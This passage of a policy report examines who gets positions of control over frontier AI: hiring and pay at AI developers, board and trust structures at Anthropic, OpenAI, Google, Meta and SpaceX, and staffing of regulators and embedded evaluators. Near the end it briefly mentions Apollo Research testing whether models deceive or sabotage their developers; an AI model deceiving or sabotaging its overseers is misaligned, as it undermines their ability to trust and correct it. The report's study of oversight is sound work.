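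SignalFire's average also covers many companies, and OpenAI may differ from it. TechCrunch gives Caltech, Harvard, Princeton, Yale and Stanford as examples of top universities. In Mortensen's count, these five account for about 25% of OpenAI's staff, before adding Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon or anyone with a doctorate from elsewhere. The two counts use different samples and years, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that OpenAI differs from the average.

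SignalFire advises employers to look instead for experience at one of nine AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This advice helps an engineer from a little-known university only if one of those start-ups has already hired them.

### Previous employers and pay

Nearly half of OpenAI's hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, and about a quarter came from Google alone, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, which summarises a Business Insider article. Yu's *Career opportunities at OpenAI* describes the sample as 1,300 LinkedIn profiles that Live Data Technologies tracked from January 2023 to March 2026. OpenAI had more than 4,000 workers by the end of that period, so the sample leaves out most of them.

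These four companies employ many software engineers, so it is unsurprising that a fast-growing developer would recruit from them. Who gets technical jobs at AI developers therefore depends partly on who gets hired by Google.

Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the average tenure of OpenAI's American staff at around 16 months. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled in size since 2023, so the average would be low even if nobody had left, and the figure doesn't by itself show high turnover.

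Pay has risen so far that averages are hard to interpret. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost $107,000 per worker per month that quarter. At that rate, each of its roughly 5,300 workers would cost nearly $1.3 million a year. But the cost of employing someone is not the same as their salary, and a few enormous packages can raise the average. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some leading researchers at OpenAI earned more than $10 million a year in 2025. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) opens with Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

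### Government records on 42,000 researchers

Government employment records avoid some of the problems with online profiles. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), links a database of scientific papers to the Census Bureau's confidential records of people's employers and pay. It counts someone as an AI researcher if they published most often in AI or a closely related field. It follows 42,000 such researchers from 2001 to 2021.

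By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The table shows how the two groups changed, with pay in 2015 dollars.

| | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, about 2020 | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 39 | 37 | 42 | 42 |
| Women among AI researchers | 19% | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| Women among top earners | 11% | 12% | 8% | 18% |
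| Pay of the top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |

Women's share grew by 13 percentage points in universities but by only 4 in industry, and it barely changed among industry's top earners. If women were rare in industry only because few of them studied AI, their share should have grown at a similar rate in both. Women may have been less interested in the jobs on offer, or companies may have been less interested in hiring them, and the records don't show which. Women in industry also earned about 28% less than men on average, a slightly wider gap than in the previous decade.

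The only comparable figure for a single developer is weak. The *Anthropic talent report* puts the share of women among its 61 research engineers at 28.6%. No whole number of people out of 61 produces that percentage, so the calculation must have left some of the engineers out.

The US-born share of industry's AI researchers fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19% and the share born in India from 8% to 10%. The number of US-born researchers still grew by about 4,300 because the field was expanding. Over the same period, the Asian share rose from 33% to 40%, the white share fell from 63% to 56%, and the Black share fell from 3% to 2%.

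Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of similar age and field who moved to another university in the same year. They chose this comparison group because people who change jobs may already differ from people who don't. Three years later, those who had moved to industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers than those who had moved to another university, and obtaining about six times as many patents. Their earnings had also risen 63% more. About 70% of those who left universities remained in industry during the five years after leaving.

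The study has three major limitations for this report. It omits engineers who never published a paper, and Anthropic's account of its own staff suggests that there are many. Its data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the recent surge in pay. It also counts every employer outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals and banks. The finding that young researchers increasingly went to established companies needs caution too, because the paper defines these as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to qualify.

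### Skills that need a great many chips

Anyone with a laptop can learn how a language model works and train a tiny one, but training a very large one takes thousands of chips running at once, some of which fail partway through. Settings that suit a small model can also ruin a large one after weeks of expensive computation. People learn to prevent these failures mainly by working on large training runs, which few organisations can pay for.

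Academic labs independently built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10% by the 2020s, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. The article also cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report*, which found that the share of people going to companies after a doctorate in AI rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going to academia fell from 41.6% to 20%.

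A student cannot practise large-scale training without joining a company that does it, but companies prefer applicants who have already practised. Senior academics face the same problem, which is one reason so many have left universities. 爱范儿 reports that The Atlantic, in a rough count, found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. One of them, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, said when she joined Google DeepMind that research on the safety of frontier models required the kind of data, computing power and budget that a company has.

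Professors left universities for AI companies at a faster rate in 2026. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 cites a report by The Information that names several of them, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. He says it would be very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment after having industry's resources.

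Before ChatGPT, leading labs let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time so they could go on teaching, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). When one of these academics leaves the university entirely, its students lose a teacher who knows how the largest systems work. This matters most to students who have no other way to meet someone with that knowledge.

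Some professors join AI developers to do work other than training models. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economists to study AI's effect on jobs, according to a Washington Post article that Jewish World Review reprinted as *AI poaching*. They may influence what governments think about AI without having any say over a model.

There are ways around the loop. If half of Anthropic's technical staff arrived without experience in machine learning, the company must be willing to teach it. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or contributions to open-source software at the top of their résumés, and anyone is free to produce these. But they take months of unpaid work, which is easier for someone without rent to pay or relatives to support. If the résumé analysis is right, many of the hires without machine-learning experience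 had spent a decade running huge computer systems at Google or Meta, and that experience is equally hard to get.

### Referrals and moves between a few employers

If two applicants do equally well in a coding test, but someone on the team has worked with one of them for two years, the manager can know more about how reliable that applicant is. Preferring the known applicant is a sensible way to avoid a bad hire, but it gives an advantage to people who have already worked with members of the team. The counts of previous employers cannot show how often this happens, because online profiles list where someone worked but not who recommended them.

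Publicly known moves suggest that personal ties matter a good deal in hiring for top jobs. Nolan reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, built a 60-person team for her own start-up in 2025, hiring 20 of its members from OpenAI before she announced the company. People also move back. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up, was returning to OpenAI in summer 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic that same summer. Axios describes the companies as hiring from the same small pool of researchers, who choose employers partly for computing power and influence over what gets built.

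That last motive suggests that the people who move most easily between developers are also the ones who can bargain for control, which an outsider who wins an entry-level job cannot do.

Interviews can subtly favour insiders. Axios (2026) reports that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company, and that one question is about putting the mission ahead of the share price. A company that thinks its product could be dangerous has good reason to ask this, but people who already move in AI safety circles will know what a thoughtful answer sounds like, while an equally sincere applicant from elsewhere may not.

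Google DeepMind has reportedly enforced contract clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, and has kept paying them during that time. These clauses restrict insiders and could slightly help outsiders if a rival needs someone at once, but they don't give outsiders the experience that the rival wants.

### Visas

Nationality can exclude an applicant even if every interviewer would hire them. Most of Anthropic's staff are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and someone without the right to work in the United States generally needs an employer to sponsor a visa. The employer must be willing to accept the cost and delay, and the government may still refuse the visa. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards "for eligible roles", which leaves the company to decide which roles qualify.

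Employers have the strongest reason to sponsor visas for the people who are hardest to replace. A well-known researcher can expect a company to handle the paperwork, whereas a promising beginner abroad competes with local beginners who don't need sponsorship. The beginner's best route may be a doctorate at an American university, which requires admission, money and a student visa.

More than half of industry's AI researchers in 2011–2021 were born abroad, according to the NBER figures, so American companies have not confined these jobs to people born in the United States. This does not show that the barrier is low, because the figures cover only people who took these jobs. They do not show how many equally able people never applied, or received an offer and could not take it up.

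Denain and Hutcheson found that nearly half of the sales roles Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising were abroad, mainly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, with almost none in Africa or Latin America. Someone in Tokyo may therefore find it much easier to get a sales job at these companies than a technical job developing their models.

### How the jobs measure up

Advertised technical jobs come fairly close to formal equality of opportunity for people who already have the right to work where the job is. Companies test applicants on real tasks and sometimes hire people without degrees. Visa rules violate that standard for everyone else, since they exclude people for a reason unrelated to their ability.

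The most powerful research jobs are also less open to competition than the advertised ones. When Meta made its $250 million offer, it was pursuing a particular person, and nobody else could compete for the job. As with any headhunting, that may be fair if the only goal is to find the best person, but not if open competition matters too.

The university figures alone are not enough to judge whether access to these jobs meets Rawls's standard of fair equality. Suppose 1,000 people could all do the work equally well, and graduates of four universities get 38 of the 100 jobs available. If 380 of the 1,000 attended those universities, everyone has a 10% chance of getting a job and the concentration is harmless. If only 100 did, those 100 have a 38% chance and the other 900 have about a 7% chance.

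Nobody knows the true number, but the second case is probably closer to the truth. As SignalFire points out, wealthy families can pay for tutoring and tuition, and may benefit from a parent's ties to a university. Their children then meet the professors and classmates who later work at AI developers, and can afford to spend a year on unpaid research. Equally gifted people without these advantages might still get in, as some of Anthropic's staff evidently did, but their odds are almost certainly worse, and fair equality concerns those odds.

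The fall in elite credentials among technical staff between 2015 and 2023 is modest evidence that engineers in general now have better odds of getting these jobs. It is much weaker evidence that positions of control have become more open, because the number of technical jobs has grown far faster than the number of people who decide what a model may do. Those people are mostly promoted internally or hired from rival companies, so those who entered the field early, from the universities companies favoured at the time, have had the longest to reach these positions.

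## How are the people at the top of AI developers chosen?

AI developers advertise technical jobs and test the people who apply, but they fill top posts differently. In most American companies, as Anthropic explains in its account of its trust, shareholders elect the directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. Anyone who controls the election of directors can therefore change who runs the company. At the five developers below, one person or a small group has that control.

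| Company | Who chooses the directors | How the person leading its AI work got there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and seven founders can choose the other three | Dario Amodei co-founded the company |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation chooses all of them | Sam Altman co-founded the company |
| Google | Shareholders, with most votes in the hands of Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 |
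| Meta | Shareholders, with most votes in the hands of Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg co-founded the company |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with control in the hands of Elon Musk | Musk founded both SpaceX and xAI, the AI developer it now owns |

Everyone in the last column founded or co-founded a company. None of the five developers appears to have publicly invited applications for board seats or for the job of chief executive.

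### Anthropic's two blocks of votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power over Anthropic's board in stages. It was to elect one of five directors at first and three later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, Zinner reports. Shortly before the company went public, three of those seats belonged to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant.

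A majority of directors can normally replace a chief executive, so the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three objected. With one of the four seats empty, the remaining three might need the vote of a director the trust did not choose. The trustees cannot dismiss him or tell him what to build. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

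The founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from their single special share, called Class F, and issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute it. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome.

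The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. A founder can lose membership by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on a draft of the filing. Under that draft, founders' successors also counted towards the three, which could let the arrangement outlast the founders.

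Even founders are not guaranteed a position of control. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic still calls Mann a co-founder, although he is not one of the seven.

It is harder to say which block would win a serious dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. This reading probably rests on the designated seat that can go to an employee vote. The founders can fill three seats and need a fourth vote for a majority. If a designated director took their side, and the board's nominating committee and the employees agreed to keep that director against the trust's wishes, the trust could be outvoted four to three. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful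 AI?*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL.

The trust's share does not expire, so its power will grow when the founders' share ends. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. No more than three of the seven seats should come up for election in any one year, so replacing a majority would take at least two ordinary annual elections.

### How Anthropic's trustees are chosen

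In 2023, Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic wrote that it wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits, but did not describe any public call for applicants. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They must first notify the nominating committee, and Anthropic has said they choose "in consultation with" the company. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

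Directors chose the first trustees, those trustees chose later ones, and the current trustees choose most of the directors. Nobody outside the company and the trust has a vote in any of these choices.

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs was Harvard's dean of science. They are distinguished people from varied fields, and none needed to know how to train a model. But the trustees would be unlikely to notice someone equally wise who had never led a large institution.

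Overseers also move between posts within a small circle. The vacancy arose because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation the following month. Neither move suggests misconduct, but Cuéllar's shows that a company can offer a job to someone who helps choose the directors supervising its managers. This makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that trustees are independent.

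Outsiders also had trouble checking the rules. In early October, loops noted that Anthropic had not published the agreement governing the trust or a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint. In 2023, the company had disclosed that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has a simpler structure on paper. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every one of its directors. The directors can dismiss Altman, and if they refuse to, the foundation can replace them. The foundation has no shareholders to elect its board, and boards of this kind usually fill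 their own vacancies.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would have to correct a mistake may be the ones who made it. OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless someone intervenes, though, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

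OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal powers. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make employees work for someone else. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

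### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have dual-class shares, meaning some shares carry more votes than others. The founders' shares carry ten votes each. In 2025, this gave Zuckerberg about 61% of Meta's votes, and gave Page and Brin together just over half of Alphabet's.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each. The founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so the founder holds about 53% of the votes with a tenth of the shares. If the founder gives 8 shares to charity and they become ordinary one-vote shares, the founder has 20 of the 118 votes, or 17%. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but their 50.1% does not depend on how much stock they own. As Lichtenberg notes, they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

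Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and can outvote all other shareholders in board elections, so no board could remove him for long without his consent. Page and Brin no longer run Google day to day. Alphabet's board could dismiss its chief executive, but the two founders could then replace the board if they disagreed. Hassabis is in a weaker position than Zuckerberg or the Google founders because he runs a division of Google, whose management can replace him.

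Ya Libnan reports that SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power in the hands of Musk, its chief executive. In that respect, SpaceX is more like Meta than like Anthropic, where it takes four people to control the founders' share.

Special voting shares have become common among companies in general. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. People will therefore often be unable to gain control of a new developer by buying its shares.

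### Founding a rival

Someone who cannot get a top post at an existing developer could start a new company. Anthropic's seven founders did this after leaving OpenAI in 2020. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, when he was already one of the richest people in the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 for a company with about ten employees. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her company in 2025.

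All of them had money or had held a senior position at a leading developer before they began. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was not part of that group, but he ran a hedge fund that could pay for the chips.

The sums have grown greatly since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing, according to Mowshowitz. Zinner puts its combined proceeds from going public and a private share sale at about $117 billion more, after costs.

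Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases alone. Anthropic also rents a data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, a rent that Murati's $2 billion would pay for about seven weeks.

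The cost of training a single model is much lower than these totals and harder to determine. Altman said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. These figures are too old to show what a leading model costs in 2026. But DeepSeek's figure suggests that a capable team can follow the leaders for far less than it costs to be one, though followers have less influence over what the most advanced systems do.

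A newcomer must also get chips and data centres from companies that own or invest in competing AI developers. Google develops Gemini and owns 13.4% of Anthropic. SpaceX owns xAI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately when it went public, five already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. An unknown founder would ask the same suppliers for capacity without Anthropic's revenue to pay for it.

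Starting an AI developer requires capital, but investing in someone else's does not necessarily buy control of it. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, more than Google does, and both hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters. Their contracts give them some leverage over financing, which is much weaker than a right to choose directors.

No law reserves founding an AI company for a particular group, so this route to a position of control meets the formal standard of equal opportunity in one respect. It is much further from meeting Rawls's standard, because two equally gifted people who are equally keen to start a developer have very different prospects if only one has led research at OpenAI for five years. Investors may be right to prefer that person, but their preference means that anyone excluded from the leading developers early in their career will probably be unable to start a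 developer of their own later.

### The case for choosing insiders

In its filing, Anthropic defends founder control by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology and have worked together for years, and all seven have stayed since the company began. A board that changed with every swing in the share price might abandon a safety policy just when it became expensive. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan who say the special share is meant to insulate the founders from this kind of pressure.

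There is some evidence that Anthropic has accepted commercial costs. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for other work. But it did both before the founders had the special share, so neither shows that the share is necessary.

The argument for the trust is that a company's decisions can harm people who never bought its products or shares and so cannot demand better terms. Anthropic argues that AI may produce unusually large effects of this sort, from national security risks to economic disruption. Ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, so Anthropic created the trust as a stockholder whose purpose includes the interests of everyone else. On this view, selecting trustees by open competition among investors or by a shareholder vote would restore the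 problem the trust was meant to solve.

Founders might also say they deserve control because they took the risk of starting the company. That is a better argument for money than for votes. Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $21 billion the day after trading began, as a reward for that risk. The Class F share pays nothing and only gives its holders power over other people's decisions, so it needs to be justified by what that power does for those people.

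The need for knowledge and continuity can justify some of the founders' control, but not all of it. It is a reason for people who understand the company to run it, and perhaps for making them difficult to dismiss. It doesn't justify making the group's members so hard for anyone else to replace, or giving the public no part in choosing the trustees who act on its behalf. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to hold it out as an example for others.

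### Who can hold appointed boards to account?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas responded to OpenAI's crisis within days in *We need to democratize AI*. They take no position on whether the board was right to fire Altman, but argue that it gave way so quickly, despite its duty to protect human interests, because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as the authority to issue binding orders. Legitimacy depends on accountability, which at a minimum requires decision-makers to give reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's directors told staff and the public little more than that Altman had not been candid. Landemore and Tasioulas conclude that a body with a better claim to represent humanity should oversee such companies, and they favour citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected panels of the public.

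Their explanation of the board's defeat is open to doubt. Employees could leave together and investors could support them, and no statement of reasons would have removed that power. A randomly selected panel that fired Altman might have met the same revolt. A full explanation could have won over some staff, but nobody can know how many.

The complaint about accountability holds despite this doubt, and it applies to Anthropic too. The trustees do not have to tell the public why they chose a director, and the public cannot remove them if they choose badly. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, admires the trust as an experiment but calls the selection of its members "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

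Another objection is that when a company sets up its own overseer, it keeps control of what the overseer may do and how long it lasts. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) supports this with the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board.

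The comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair, because the trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, a power the Oversight Board never had at Meta. But the trust has not yet had to use this power publicly against the founders.

Landemore and Tasioulas's objection would still apply if the trustees' jobs were advertised. If 5,000 people applied and an impartial panel chose the best five, those five would have been selected more fairly than the present trustees were. But they could still refuse to explain their decisions, and the people affected could still do nothing about it.

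### Can technical staff rise to these posts?

Technical staff can rise through promotion to positions of control, such as chief scientist or chief executive. Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2017 and became its chief scientist in 2024. Murati joined in 2018, became chief technology officer, and served as interim chief executive for about two days after the board fired Altman. Sundar Pichai joined Google as a product manager in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015.

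Employees generally cannot be promoted into the positions that choose the board. Several of Anthropic's founders are researchers or engineers, including Tom Brown, who runs its computing, and Chris Olah, who leads research. They share in the founders' vote because they started the company, and an equally good researcher who joins today cannot gain a share of that vote through promotion. Anthropic's trustees must have no financial interest in the company, which in practice excludes most of its staff because they usually hold its shares. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold the controlling votes regardless of who else is promoted.

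Christiano came closest to rising from technical work to a seat of this kind. He led research on making language models safe at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later helped oversee first Anthropic and then OpenAI. Both times, people already in charge chose him from outside the company.

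## Who gets to regulate and inspect AI developers?

Governments advertise jobs at the bodies that test and regulate AI models, whereas nobody can apply for a share of the founders' vote at Anthropic. The main government bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Private organisations also inspect developers, sometimes from inside the company. A job at any of these public or private bodies is a position of control only if its holder can affect what developers do.

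The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Who can apply

Only US citizens can work for the US centre, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring.

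When the centre does hire, its rules are open in some respects. For one research post, NIST judged applicants on experience rather than degrees and gave credit for unpaid work. But applicants needed a record of peer-reviewed research, and the centre used a special power for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this power, nobody ranks the applicants, and the manager may pick anyone who meets the minimum requirements. That falls short of formal equality of opportunity, since the best-qualified applicant may not get the job.

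Another post, in cybersecurity, was open only to people who already held a top-level security clearance, because NIST wanted someone who could read classified intelligence immediately. Such a clearance requires a government agency or contractor as a sponsor, so the post was in effect reserved for people who already did secret work.

The UK institute is more open to foreigners. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, though non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting can still exclude recent arrivals, because the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. Technical applicants take one or two skills tests and have up to four interviews. In November 2026 the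 institute had no technical research posts open either.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, hires many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts, and these specialists must normally be citizens of an EU country. This requirement excludes most people at the leading developers, which are based in the United States, and British staff at Google DeepMind in London.

Each of these bodies fills its top post differently from its technical posts. The Commerce Department picks the director of the US centre. The EU AI Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a senior Commission official. Several early leaders of the UK institute came from AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.

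### Pay

The US centre offered technical staff between $121,785 and $197,200 a year in early 2026, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. Anthropic's average cost per worker over two months is higher than the top of that range.

Most offers for a London job testing AI models' safeguards were between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*. Of the top salary, £74,605 is base pay and the rest is a special allowance for technical skill. In Brussels, the European Commission pays contract specialists on its ordinary scales, with basic pay under €10,000 a month.

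Low pay at regulators may discourage researchers whom AI developers are trying to hire, which leaves more jobs open to other applicants. But it also favours people who have already made money at a developer and can afford a few years on a public salary.

### Movement between developers and regulators

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon after. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to lead AI safety work at the same institute, and later moved to OpenAI's foundation.

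In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then dropped him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

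If the Post's account is right, the objection to Burns concerned only one company, which had quarrelled with the government, and that quarrel has little to do with his fitness for the job. A general rule against hiring inspectors from the companies they would inspect would be easy to defend, but it would have excluded Burns before he was chosen and would have applied to his time at OpenAI as well.

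His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked in government science and at the research non-profit MITRE. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither Fall nor Raman came from an AI developer, so the post is not limited to people from the industry.

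The case for hiring regulators from AI developers is that developers employ most of the people who know how a very large model behaves in training and where its safeguards tend to fail. A regulator without such people may run the wrong tests or miss what a company has left out. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US centre be able to hire faster and pay competitively, and that experienced AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government.

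The case against people moving between AI developers and government is that officials who hope to work for a developer later have a reason not to annoy it now. Even officials with no such hopes may share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks are serious. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes a similar complaint about non-profits, criticising the influence of a network with links to technology money. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, replies in the article that he followed the ethics rules, and that both Biden and Trump used the same law to bring in outside AI experts.

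Barring people who have worked for AI developers from jobs at the regulator would help fewer outsiders than one might expect. Suppose 200 people in a country can judge whether a test of a frontier model is sound, and 160 of them have worked for a developer. If the regulator bars those 160, it must hire from the other 40. If it bars nobody and picks at random from the 200, about four in five of its staff will come from developers. The ban may make the regulator more independent, but people outside the 200 have no chance of being hired in either case.

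### Inspectors inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, has some of the closest access to developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

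METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than it had before. Developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, but they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose someone else or end the arrangement, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

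OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage their developers
- Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models

Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

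Two of the four already knew OpenAI well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as its independent testers. Apollo also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Experience is a good reason to choose an inspector again, but choosing on that basis makes it harder for an organisation that has never had access to be selected.

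Some inspectors also have ties to the people they inspect. METR began as a team at Christiano's non-profit, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. These ties show how few people are involved. They do not show that anyone's findings are biased, and METR has published criticism of developers' safety evidence.

Individuals can apply to work at METR, which advertises vacancies and has money to hire. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget. A rival organisation has no comparable route to inspecting a developer, because the developer decides whom to admit. METR explained in an early post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

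### The auditors promised to the White House

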